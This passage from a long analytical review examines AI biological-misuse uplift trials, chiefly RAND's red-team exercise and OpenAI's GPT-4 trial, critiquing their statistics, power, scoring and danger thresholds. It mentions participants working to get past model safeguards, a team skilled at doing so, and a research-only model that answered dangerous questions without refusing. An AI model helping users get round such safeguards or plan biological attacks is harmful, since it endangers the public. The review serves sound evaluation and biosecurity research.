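| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). Teams with model A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with model B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). None of these differences is close to statistically significant at the usual cutoff of p < 0.05, so the dispute over correcting for multiple comparisons that followed OpenAI's trial does not arise here.

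A p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. People often misread such a result as evidence of no effect. We can calculate a confidence interval from the published scores to find out how large an effect the trial leaves open.

The spread of the scores determines how wide the interval is. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is 0.34 for the four internet-only teams and 0.99 for the eight teams with a model. Since these differ, the right tool is Welch's test, which doesn't assume that both groups vary equally. The standard error, meaning the typical size of the error in the estimated difference, is

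√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) ≈ 0.46

Dividing −0.22 by 0.46 gives about −0.49, the test statistic that Mouton and colleagues reported. With so few teams, a 95 percent interval extends about 2.24 standard errors in each direction, from roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points.

So the scores are compatible with the models having made plans much worse or noticeably better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* treats a gain as large enough to matter in practice if it covers at least 10 percent of a scale's range, which is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 9. A gain of that size would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, out of the untenable range and to the same score as the best internet-only plan.

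For model A alone, the same method gives an interval from about −1.8 to +2.0, which rules out almost no effect of interest. Comparing teams within each scenario, to allow for some scenarios being harder, lowers the standard error but leaves only four differences to analyse, and the interval is still wide, from about −1.4 to +1.0.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Both figures are somewhat optimistic. An observed gap of 1.0 would just have reached significance, but a true effect of 1.0 would produce a smaller observed gap about half the time. The trial would have had the customary 80 percent statistical power only if the true effect were about 1.4 points or more. With the spread in these scores, an observed gap of 0.22 would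 reach significance only with about 16 times as many teams, or around 190.

A gain of half a point would be a more useful target, since policymakers worry about the benefit a model provides. An 80 percent chance of detecting that gain would require roughly 80 teams.

Later reviews have made RAND's trial look larger than it was. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) gave its sample size as 45 and compared that with the 100 participants in OpenAI's trial. But RAND's participants worked in teams that each produced one plan, and nine of the 45 were in extra teams outside the main comparison. That comparison therefore had only 12 plans, while OpenAI's participants worked alone and produced 100 separate results. Using eight judges made each plan's score more reliable but couldn't make up for the small number of plans.

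### What uniformly low scores can hide

None of the 12 main plans was satisfactory, with scores ranging from 1.98 to 5.11. The lack of satisfactory plans is somewhat reassuring, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with internet-only teams. But by the calculation used for the hackathon in the previous section, 0 satisfactory plans from 8 teams with a model is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31 percent for teams like these.

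Low scores also make a comparison less sensitive. If a test is so hard that everyone does badly, it may fail to separate people who differ in ability, which psychologists call a floor effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that a plan has six essential parts, and an internet-only team gets two right while a team with a model gets four right. Neither plan would work, so a judge asked about feasibility might reasonably give both a 3, even though the model closed half the gap between the internet-only plan and a workable one.

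RAND's judges distinguished between bad plans, as not all of their scores were at the very bottom of the scale. But they gave only two scores to a plan that took a team up to 240 hours, and combining those scores into one for viability hid more detail. In the third scenario, the team with model A scored 4.50 for operations, against 3.00 for the internet-only team, but the model A team's biology score of 1.25, the lowest of any team, lowered its viability score to 2.37.

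Across the four scenarios, teams with model A scored higher than the internet-only teams on operational feasibility three times and tied once, with an average gain of 0.88 points (p = 0.14; 95 percent interval about −0.5 to +2.3). Mouton and colleagues thought the gain might be random, since they had compared two models on two kinds of feasibility and teams with a model averaged higher in only one of the four comparisons. They may be right, but this is the one result that could plausibly reflect a useful effect, and four teams on each side are too few to tell.

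Walsh suggested comparing why plans failed, because two plans with the same score can fail in different ways. Mouton and colleagues proposed something similar for future trials, with separate scores for more parts of each plan. Later evidence supports the idea. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, researchers expected 18.8 percent of the internet-only group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to complete a core set of tasks, and calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group. Far fewer people finished than expected, so even the largest study of its type had too little power for its main comparison. Scores for progress through the steps showed effects that a count of successes had missed.

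### Why the make-up of the teams mattered so much

The main teams' scores varied by about 0.9 points around their group averages, four times the gap between those averages. Some of that variation came from the scenarios, since the judges thought the second was the easiest biologically. Much of it came from differences between the teams' members. Mouton and colleagues reported that teams differed in their knowledge of relevant research, the time members could commit, and how they interpreted the task. Some teams decided that the stated objective was out of reach and pursued a less ambitious one.

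The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, which no other team did. It also had the lowest score of the four internet-only teams, and the researchers suspected that it had underperformed. Overall, the teams with a model trailed the internet-only teams by 0.22 points. This gap grows to 0.57 if the fourth scenario is excluded and shrinks to 0.04 if the third is excluded instead. With only four teams of each kind, random assignment could not be relied on to even out differences between teams.

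Three extra teams showed how much a team's members could affect its score. All three worked on the third scenario with a model. Two had members with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One scored 2.12 using model A, and the other scored 1.25 using model B. The researchers added the third team partway through, after seeing the main teams struggle to get useful answers. Its members were highly experienced with language models, including in getting past their safeguards, but had no background in biology or operations. Using model B, they scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams.

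With the same scenario and model, one team scored 1.25, a main team 3.24 and another team 5.24. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's composition seemed to matter more than access to a model.

The top score warrants some caution because that team started and finished later than the others, so only four experts judged its plan, and they never met to discuss it. For the other plans, scores fell by an average of more than 0.50 points after discussion. If the top plan had lost 0.50, it would have scored 4.74, below the best of the main teams but still more than a point above every other team in its scenario.

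From the chat logs and conversations with the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature, not to its skill with language models. The central ideas of its operational plan didn't come from the model either. The literature the team read was biological research, though Walsh described it as literature about language models. The difference matters because, on RAND's account, people without a biology background did well by reading biology papers, which anyone with access to them could do.

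The extra teams are weak evidence about what a model adds, because none of them worked without one. Of all the teams in the trial, the two with little biology background were the most like the non-experts who worry policymakers. Their low scores show that a model did not bring them up to the level of the main teams, but they might have done just as badly, or much worse, without it.

### The case for open-ended scenarios

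A narrower task would have produced less variation, but Mouton and colleagues chose open scenarios deliberately. They argued that real attackers are inventive and that actual threats often differ from predicted ones, so a fixed list of test questions would produce defences that work only against the threats on the list. They aimed to cover a broad range of possibilities and "to narrow the chances of ever being too wrong".

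Messick's standard that tasks should represent the whole of a skill supports using an open-ended test, in which participants must decide for themselves what to do, as a real attacker would. Walsh agreed that the open format made the results easier to generalise, but noted that judging such varied plans took many experts.

An open task needs more teams, because each team may end up solving a different problem. RAND had only one internet-only team per scenario, so it could not tell a difficult scenario from a weak team. The researchers partly accepted this. Their proposals for future work included giving every team the same background information and more specific guidance, to remove variation unrelated to the models. Teams would still be free to choose an approach.

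Other researchers have since changed the design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, describes a study in which teams of two had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack. Meta ran a preliminary study to work out how many participants it needed, and the full study found no significant uplift. Six hours is much less than RAND allowed, but shorter sessions make it easier to recruit more teams.

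*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports a study, run by Amazon researchers with outside specialists, that had 45 to 49 participants in each of its three biology groups. People in one group wrote a plan without a model on the first day and revised it with a model on the second. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between people that complicated RAND's trial. But a second day of work can improve a plan even without a model, and the study had no group that revised without one to measure that effect. The researchers also compared separate groups who planned from scratch, and required a gain in both comparisons before calling it material. They found no material uplift in biology.

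Developers still run small trials. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing help from a new language model, Beam, with help from an existing one, Kimi K3. The developers acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant's score was a marked outlier, but still concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial is weak evidence for that conclusion because it was small and had no internet-only group.

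### Refusals and what the models could do

RAND tested models with their safeguards in place, which limits what the result shows about the models' abilities. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to searching the internet. One team said it "defaulted to using Google instead". These teams spent much of their time working as the internet-only teams did, so it is unsurprising that the two groups scored about the same.

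The trial therefore measured the effect of being offered a model, which can be much smaller than the effect of the model's answers. In an invented example, a model would raise a plan's score by 1.5 points if it answered every question. If it refused four questions in five, the gain might be only 0.3 points, which a trial of 12 teams would almost certainly miss.

The effect of being offered the model is the right measure for a company deciding whether to offer a chatbot with its safeguards on, but not for a decision about publishing a model's weights, since the hackathon showed how cheaply people can remove safeguards. Mouton and colleagues noted that they had not examined models without safeguards or models with further training.

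Refusals explain less about model B's results. It discussed attacks more readily, yet its teams had the lower average score. Some teams had to ask several times before it answered, it gave useful material in small pieces, and its answers needed checking. The model B team in the first scenario said it had the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12, so a team's satisfaction with a model was evidently a poor guide to the quality of its plan.

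Using a model can also make work worse. Mouton and colleagues cited an experiment in which management consultants using a language model were 19 percent less likely to reach correct solutions on tasks beyond the model's abilities. Model B may have had a similar effect, but the researchers said they lacked the evidence to explain its lower scores.

The chat logs support a reassuring conclusion better than the p-value does, because their value as evidence doesn't depend on the number of teams in the same way. Mouton and colleagues read all the logs and found some troubling answers, but none that gave a team critical information it could not have found online. This check has the same weakness as 1a3orn's searches, because the researchers already knew what to look for. It also would not capture time saved, the only benefit that the model A team in the first scenario reported.

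### From the report to the headline

RAND published an interim report in October 2023, before it had scores to compare. A newsletter item about the report, RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), warned that models could produce "concerning outputs that could assist in planning a biological attack", but added that nobody yet knew whether these went beyond what was already online. The final report discusses the same two outputs the newsletter gave as examples. By then the researchers had compared the models' answers with public sources, and they called the two outputs "unfortunate" instead of harmful.

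At the end of the final report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They claimed only that, within the limits of their method, they had found no substantial advantage from using a model compared with the internet alone.

RAND was much less careful in its publicity. DailyAI (2024) quoted the headline "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), another newsletter item, went further, describing existing models as "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The trial can't support that description. It found no statistically significant improvement in plan scores, and some teams said a model had helped them find information.

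The report itself, and not only its publicity, contains a stronger version of the conclusion. Its key findings place attack planning beyond the "capability frontier" of the models, meaning the limit of what they can usefully help with. The researchers later wrote that they had not measured how far beyond the frontier it lay, "only that it does". But the interval reaches +0.8, so the trial didn't establish that planning lies beyond the frontier at all. RAND's catalogue entry came closer to what the trial found by stating that using the models "did not measurably change the risk", although the trial measured the quality of plans and not the risk of an attack.

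Much of the confusion comes from the word "significant", which means "large" in ordinary English but in statistics describes a result that chance alone would rarely produce. A small trial can fail to find a statistically significant increase even when there is a large one. Peppin and colleagues quoted a US commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon. They also summarised the studies with an internet comparison as all finding a non-significant increase in risk, although the average in RAND's trial went down.

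Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific was involved in both RAND's trial and OpenAI's. For RAND, it supplied 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight judges, and helped design the study. The agreement between the two results is therefore somewhat less persuasive than agreement between unconnected teams would be, though the firm's involvement doesn't make either result wrong.

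RAND later published a paper with nearly the opposite main conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples of models' answers to argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

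## Scoring and statistics in OpenAI's trial of 100 people

OpenAI's trial compared 100 individuals, avoiding the main weakness of RAND's study, its small sample of 12 teams. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on average, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on how OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Design and results

Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI recruited 50 experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25.

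Everyone did the same five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in random order. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the scoring guides. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and all but two people finished.

The researchers used five measures. Gryphon's graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps) and innovation (whether it offered new approaches). The other two were how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

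With GPT-4, experts gained an average of 0.88 points in accuracy and 0.82 in completeness, while students gained 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant. Innovation scores were low in every group, and there was no evidence that GPT-4 saved time or made the tasks feel easier.

The hackathon team argued that models are dangerous because they make information easier to find and understand. OpenAI tested something close to that claim by measuring time and difficulty, and found no support for it. But with 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest reduction in either, and participants with a five-hour session may have had little reason to hurry.

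### The Bonferroni correction

OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on every measure, for each task and each cohort. It didn't state how many tests it ran, so the calculations below assume 50 (five measures for each of five tasks in each of two cohorts).

At the usual cutoff of p < 0.05, a single test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the model makes no difference. Running 50 tests gives chance 50 opportunities. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

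1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

A researcher who ran all 50 and announced whichever came out significant would nearly always have something to announce, even about a useless model. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the cutoff by the number of tests:

0.05 / 50 = 0.001

After correction for multiple comparisons, a difference counts as significant only if p is below 0.001, which keeps the probability of any false positive across all the tests to at most 5 percent. This limit holds whether or not the tests are independent, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they overlap. OpenAI's tests overlapped a lot, because the same graders scored accuracy and completeness from the same answers.

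The correction also makes the significance of a result on one measure depend on how many other measures the researchers include. If OpenAI had left out innovation and self-rated difficulty, it would have run 30 tests with a cutoff of about 0.0017. A gain in accuracy with a p-value of 0.0015 would then have been significant.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore made no correction. The footnote doesn't specify a cohort, but it probably refers to the experts, because the students' gain of 0.25 could have been significant only if their total scores hardly varied.

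On that reading, we can estimate the uncertainty in the experts' gain. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test requires a gain of about 1.68 standard errors at the 0.05 level and about 3.27 at the 0.001 level. The gain of 0.88 points was significant at 0.05 but not at 0.001, so its standard error was between about 0.27 and 0.52 points. The upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval was therefore between about 1.4 and 1.9 points, and the lower end between about −0.2 and +0.3.

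In its headline finding, OpenAI reported "at most" a mild uplift, as if its estimate were an upper limit, but the data were consistent with a gain up to about twice as large as the one observed. OpenAI was less reassuring in the discussion section, where it wrote that access to the version of GPT-4 the experts used may increase their ability to find information about biological threats.

Coverage of the trial focused on its headline result. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, reported the result for the news site Semafor as good news, "sort of". Two months after the trial, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #33* took the RAND and OpenAI trials to suggest that current chatbots "do not substantially increase" marginal risk. It mentioned the objection that OpenAI's standard for significance was too strict. However, OpenAI's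 results were too uncertain to rule out a substantial increase.

### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, published the best-known critique in February 2024. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis. He said OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that a model makes people more accurate, and could have tested it once. He concluded that the correction was inappropriate and hid a result that should have worried people, though he thought the mistake was probably inadvertent.

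The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *AI 49 bioweapon testing begins* (2024), calling the conclusion a "Bad Use of Statistical Significance Testing". Mowshowitz wrote that if a study is too small and finds a difference that would matter, the right response is to repeat it with more statistical power.

Marcus is right that dividing the significance threshold by 50 makes little sense for the question most readers cared about, which was whether GPT-4 made experts more accurate overall. The answer to that does not depend on how difficult students found a particular task. The correction was appropriate for the separate comparisons, where a reader might otherwise have singled out whichever task showed the largest gap.

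An uncorrected test of total accuracy is convincing only if the researchers chose that measure before seeing the scores, and OpenAI did not describe doing so. Accuracy was the natural choice, but completeness was also plausible. Two measures in two cohorts make four tests, which would put the corrected cutoff at 0.0125. It is unclear from the footnote whether the experts' gain would have met that cutoff, because the text gives no p-value for it. Marcus proposed the best solution, repeating the trial with more experts and a single test registered in advance.

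Some of Marcus's other statistics are weaker. When OpenAI counted high scores, experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Coin flips are independent of each other, but the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put the abler experts in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have done better on every task.

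Marcus also quoted a friend with statistical expertise, who predicted that a test combining the five outcome measures would show a "massively significant" effect because 9 of 10 comparisons favoured GPT-4. This has the same problem, and Marcus did not report running the test, although OpenAI had published its raw data.

Finally, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test or reported its p-values. In the appendix, OpenAI does say that it used a one-sided t-test and that a second kind of test gave the same results. Marcus's complaint about p-values is fair for the main comparison of accuracy.

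### What groups of 25 could detect

Marcus also objected that the groups were too small, and a power calculation supports this. The smallest true difference that a test will usually detect is approximately

d = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2/n)

Here d is the difference in standard deviations, n is the number of people in each group, z₁ depends on the cutoff for significance, and z₂ depends on the desired power. For a one-sided test at 0.05, z₁ is 1.645. For the customary 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.842. With 25 people in each group,

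d = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.70

Correcting for 50 tests lowers the cutoff to 0.001 and raises z₁ to 3.090:

d = (3.090 + 0.842) × √(2/25) ≈ 1.11

The calculation assumes that scores in both groups are equally spread and roughly follow a bell curve. An exact calculation for small samples gives slightly larger figures.

If scores on one task had a standard deviation of 2 points, a true gain would have had to be about 1.4 points for the trial to have a good chance of detecting it without the correction, and about 2.2 points with it. The experts' average gain was 0.88 points. Averages over five tasks vary less than scores on one task, which helps explain why the gain in total accuracy could be statistically significant without the correction.

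OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. Its sample of 100 people was still normal for the field, since the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants.

Cost and the risk of spreading dangerous knowledge were both obstacles to a larger trial. According to Walsh, OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the correction would take about 124 experts in each group, or 248 in total. At five hours each, their fees would come to about $124,000, before any spending on vetting, software and security. OpenAI also deliberately kept the number of participants low because everyone who takes part learns something about creating biological threats. Similar trials by other developers would add to the number of people with such knowledge.

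Adjusting scores for participants' prior skill in biology would reduce this problem. If everyone first took a short test on harmless biology, and the results had a correlation of 0.7 with trial scores, adjusting for the test results would remove about half of the variation between people. Then 25 people would provide roughly as much information as 49 without the adjustment. OpenAI collected information on participants' backgrounds and could have adjusted for that instead, though less effectively.

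### False alarms and missed dangers

OpenAI questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. It had designed the trial as a "tripwire", a test meant to show when a model may have become dangerous enough to need closer study. Common statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, in which researchers report an effect that doesn't exist. OpenAI argued that a false negative could be much worse for a tripwire, because people would go on trusting a warning system that had failed.

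By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a cutoff of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. The table shows what each cutoff would mean for a trial like OpenAI's, using the same assumptions as before.

| Cutoff (one-sided) | Difference detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations | People per group for 80% power at 0.5 |
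|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, no correction | 0.70 | 55% | 50 |
| 0.005, *Principles and Guidelines* | 0.97 | 21% | 94 |
| 0.001, corrected for 50 tests | 1.11 | 9% | 124 |

With the correction, the trial would have missed a true difference of half a standard deviation about nine times in ten. This made it a poor early warning, because a missed danger could have led a company to release a model without adequate safeguards, whereas a false alarm would have led to a larger study.

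The stricter cutoff makes more sense for a claim that others will treat as settled, such as a published estimate of how much AI helps novices. A company could reasonably use a lenient cutoff when deciding whether to investigate and a strict one when announcing its findings. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends reporting the strength of evidence by degrees, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. This would have suited OpenAI's result much better than calling it "not significant".

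OpenAI's analysis didn't follow its own argument. Its one-sided tests made improvements slightly easier to detect by lowering the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 1.645, but the correction then raised it to 3.09.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a later Amazon study that kept the Bonferroni correction and also required a minimum gain of 10 percent of the scale. On OpenAI's scale from 1 to 10, that would be 0.9 points, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would have fallen just short. A minimum effect prevents a trivial gain in a very large trial from being treated as a concern, but it doesn't help a small trial detect a serious one. The paper wrongly lists OpenAI's trial among evaluations that had no control group or random assignment.

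### What the accuracy and completeness scores measured

OpenAI's scoring was not additive, because a participant who missed a basic step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same section of the answer. This made it unclear what a point of accuracy meant, and a larger sample would not have resolved that.

In a hypothetical section with five steps worth 2 points each, someone who gets only the first step wrong scores 0, while someone who gets only the last step wrong scores 8, even though both know four of the five steps.

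OpenAI reasoned that failure at a basic step would prevent success at every later step. This is sensible, and it brings the score closer to measuring whether a procedure would work. But a real attacker could notice and correct an early mistake, while a participant handing in a written answer could not. The rule also affects which kinds of help the test detects. A model that supplied the missing first step in this example would raise the score by 10 points, while one that corrected a later mistake would have no effect until the first step was right.

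The penalty for an early error applied only within a section, so Walsh overstated the problem a little by saying that someone who makes such an error scores about the same as someone who found nothing correct. But Walsh was right to suggest studying which steps people missed and why, as with RAND's plans.

A higher completeness score didn't necessarily mean better understanding. OpenAI noticed that answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to contain more relevant details. It pointed out that language models write at length, whereas people searching the internet don't always write down everything they find. Someone who read and understood a full description of a method might record only half of it, and could then score lower than someone who pasted in a model's answer.

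This is a clear case of construct-irrelevant variance, and *Principles and Guidelines* lists wordiness as one of its causes in AI trials. Wordiness may have affected accuracy too, since a key step earned credit only if the participant wrote it down. OpenAI could have checked how much of the gain came from copying by asking participants about their answers afterwards, with the model switched off. This test would have been imperfect, because a real attacker could keep the model on.

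Long answers may also have weakened the blinding. The experts' version of GPT-4 wrote especially long lists (18 items in one case where the standard version gave 10), so a grader might have guessed who had used it. OpenAI did not report whether graders could tell.

There is little evidence about how reliable the grades were. One Gryphon specialist scored the answers, a second confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. A second grader who can see the first one's scores may be reluctant to change them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for evaluators to publish a measure of agreement between graders, but OpenAI's text gives none. Inconsistent grading would have added random variation, making a real effect harder to detect.

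### Why the two cohorts are not comparable

The experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students', but the two cohorts differed in much more than expertise. Mowshowitz suggested that experts knew what questions to ask, which would imply that models mainly help people who are already capable. Marcus drew a similar conclusion from the high scores.

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
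| Model | Research-only GPT-4, trained to answer directly | Standard GPT-4, with safeguards |
| Conversations with a refusal (keyword check) | About 1% | About 10% |
| Used language models daily before the trial | Very few | About half |
| Supervision | In person at a secure site, with a proctor watching screens | Live sessions without that added security |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gain in completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

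Only the experts had the research-only model, which did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI restricted access to it for security reasons, and observed that participants with the standard model spent a fair amount of time trying to get past its safeguards. The experts' larger gain could therefore have come from their knowledge, the research-only model, or both. The trial would have needed experts with the standard model and students with the research-only one to separate these effects.

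Differences in supervision may also have affected the results. About half the students already used language models every day, and those in the internet-only group had more opportunity to break the rules by using one than experts whose screens a proctor was watching. Any who did would have raised the internet-only scores and made GPT-4 look less useful, but there is no evidence that this happened.

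OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts, partly because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25. The student result is therefore weak evidence about the non-experts mentioned in Executive Order 14110. The expert result concerns a model the public could not use.

OpenAI dealt with the main problem in its next trial, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), by making both experts and novices eligible for all three conditions (the internet, the standard model and a research-only version). But the card shows the pass rates only in a chart and doesn't state the number of participants or any statistical test, so readers can learn less from this better-designed trial than from the earlier one.

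### The analysis at 8 out of 10

Average scores can rise without anyone coming close to success, so OpenAI also counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. Only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the task, but OpenAI reasoned that scores near 10 were also concerning. The next section, on danger thresholds, discusses whether 8 was the right level.

More people reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On the task that Marcus highlighted, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Marcus described this as experts being four times more likely to succeed. That ratio is correct for the trial, but only five people reached 8. If those five would have done so with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about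 17 percent of the time. The trial would have needed about 76 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true increase in the success rate from 4 to 16 percent.

OpenAI also counted how many of the five tasks each person completed with a score of 8 or above. Experts with GPT-4 again did better, and OpenAI called the effect size moderately large, though the difference was not statistically significant. A cutoff of 7 gave similar results. Cutoffs of 9 and 10 were of little use because hardly anyone scored that high on four of the five tasks.

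Marcus objected that any cutoff is arbitrary and discards information, since a rise from 3 to 7 counts as no improvement. That is true, and the lost information is why the analysis needed more people than a comparison of averages would. But uplift is a change in the chance of success, and counting the people who nearly succeed measures that more closely than an average does, so OpenAI was right to report the count as well as the average.

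### Walsh's critique and the number of scenarios

In an article published in March 2024, after the argument about the correction had become public, Walsh reported that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant". This claim is broader than OpenAI's footnote, which covers only total accuracy and does not suggest that the results for completeness, or for each separate task, would have been significant.

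Walsh also asked who should run these trials. A company that tests its own model will appear to have a conflict of interest, but independent researchers may not get access to unreleased versions like the one OpenAI's experts used. The dispute over the correction shows why this matters, because OpenAI's method made its own product look safer, even if the company chose it in good faith.

The five tasks in OpenAI's trial involved different biological agents and unrelated processes, so participants were not working through successive steps of one attack. Walsh's further criticism, that OpenAI "used just one threat scenario" that might not represent others, therefore misdescribes the trial.

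Walsh's concern about generalising still applies after the correction, because the trial had only one task for each stage. Recruiting more people would have given a more precise estimate of how much GPT-4 helped with those five tasks, but no information about how much it would have helped with other tasks. If GPT-4 was unusually good or bad at the task chosen for a stage, the result for that stage would have been just as distorted with 1,000 participants. An uplift researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on untested pathways.

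Walsh recognised that fixed tasks were practical because one or two specialists could grade everyone against the same guide. OpenAI could have tested a wider range of tasks, without exposing more people to dangerous information, by writing several for each stage and giving each participant a random selection. Graders would have needed more scoring guides, but the results would have shown how much GPT-4's usefulness varied from task to task.

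## What result would count as dangerous

The argument over OpenAI's trial was about whether a gain of 0.88 points was real. Agreeing that it was real would not have settled whether it was dangerous, because OpenAI had not set a danger threshold in advance. A danger threshold is the result at which an evaluator says a model poses enough risk to require action. Without one, the same score can be reported as reassuring or alarming. AI companies published their first findings on biological misuse without any threshold, and the thresholds they adopted later in 2023 depended on words such as "substantially" and "meaningfully".

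### Findings without criteria

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test it. Those who tested for weapons risks put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main risk came from the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to non-experts. It also reported that answers were often vague or impractical, and that longer answers were more likely to contain errors.

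This was a comparison with existing resources, ten months before OpenAI published its trial, but it is very hard to interpret. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or testers, or explain how accuracy was judged. It pooled nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, so the hours saved may have had nothing to do with biology. The testers were also specialists, who already know which answers to believe, while OpenAI concluded that the information would most help people without scientific training.

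In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Gaulkin (2023) interviewed Lauren Kahn, one of the testers, for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Kahn had spent about 10 hours with the model, mostly using a version without safety training, and "didn't think it was that scary". She had mainly examined disinformation, hacking and threats to military systems, so her opinion is weak evidence about biology. Gaulkin also reported that nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with other methods, which suggests that the comparison in the system card was informal.

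Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes more than 150 hours of work by biosecurity experts, who used the company's model without the monitoring that applied to the public version. They found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse and let people do things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects "likely small today" but expected serious risks within two to three years.

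The 150 hours measure effort, and a reader cannot use them to estimate danger. The table shows what else was missing from the two accounts.

| What a reader would need | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Withheld, apart from one harmless sample exchange | Withheld |
| Scores | "Several hours" saved in some cases, with no totals | Quantitative tests mentioned, no results given |
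| Comparison | Search engines, with no number of people or questions | A judgement relative to the internet, with no data |
| Cut-off for danger | None | None |

Both companies withheld details because they considered them an information hazard. Anthropic called its findings "highly sensitive", and Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's weapons testing, said the aim was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. This justifies keeping the questions secret, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding how many there were, the share that the model answered correctly, or the share that would have worried the company. A would-be attacker might learn from a published score that a model is worth trying, but could have learned the same from Anthropic's statement that models sometimes gave expert-level answers.

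Anthropic identified the biggest gap in its own evidence when it listed "a very important experiment" for the future: measuring how much faster people can make progress towards harm with a model than with a search engine. It had therefore reached a conclusion about marginal risk before making the measurement that the conclusion needed. The conclusion may still be right, since experienced biologists can often tell whether an answer would be hard to find by searching. But it was an expert opinion, and 1a3orn was right to give it only modest weight.

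### The forecast to the Senate

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the same findings to a US Senate subcommittee the day before the company published its account. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He said models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation", he said, suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

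Amodei and OpenAI described different dangers. OpenAI's system card was about models speeding up long searches for public information, which a test could measure in hours saved. Amodei was concerned about models supplying knowledge missing from public sources. A test could measure that only by checking whether people with a model complete steps that people with only the internet fail. A model could save people many hours without supplying any of the missing knowledge.

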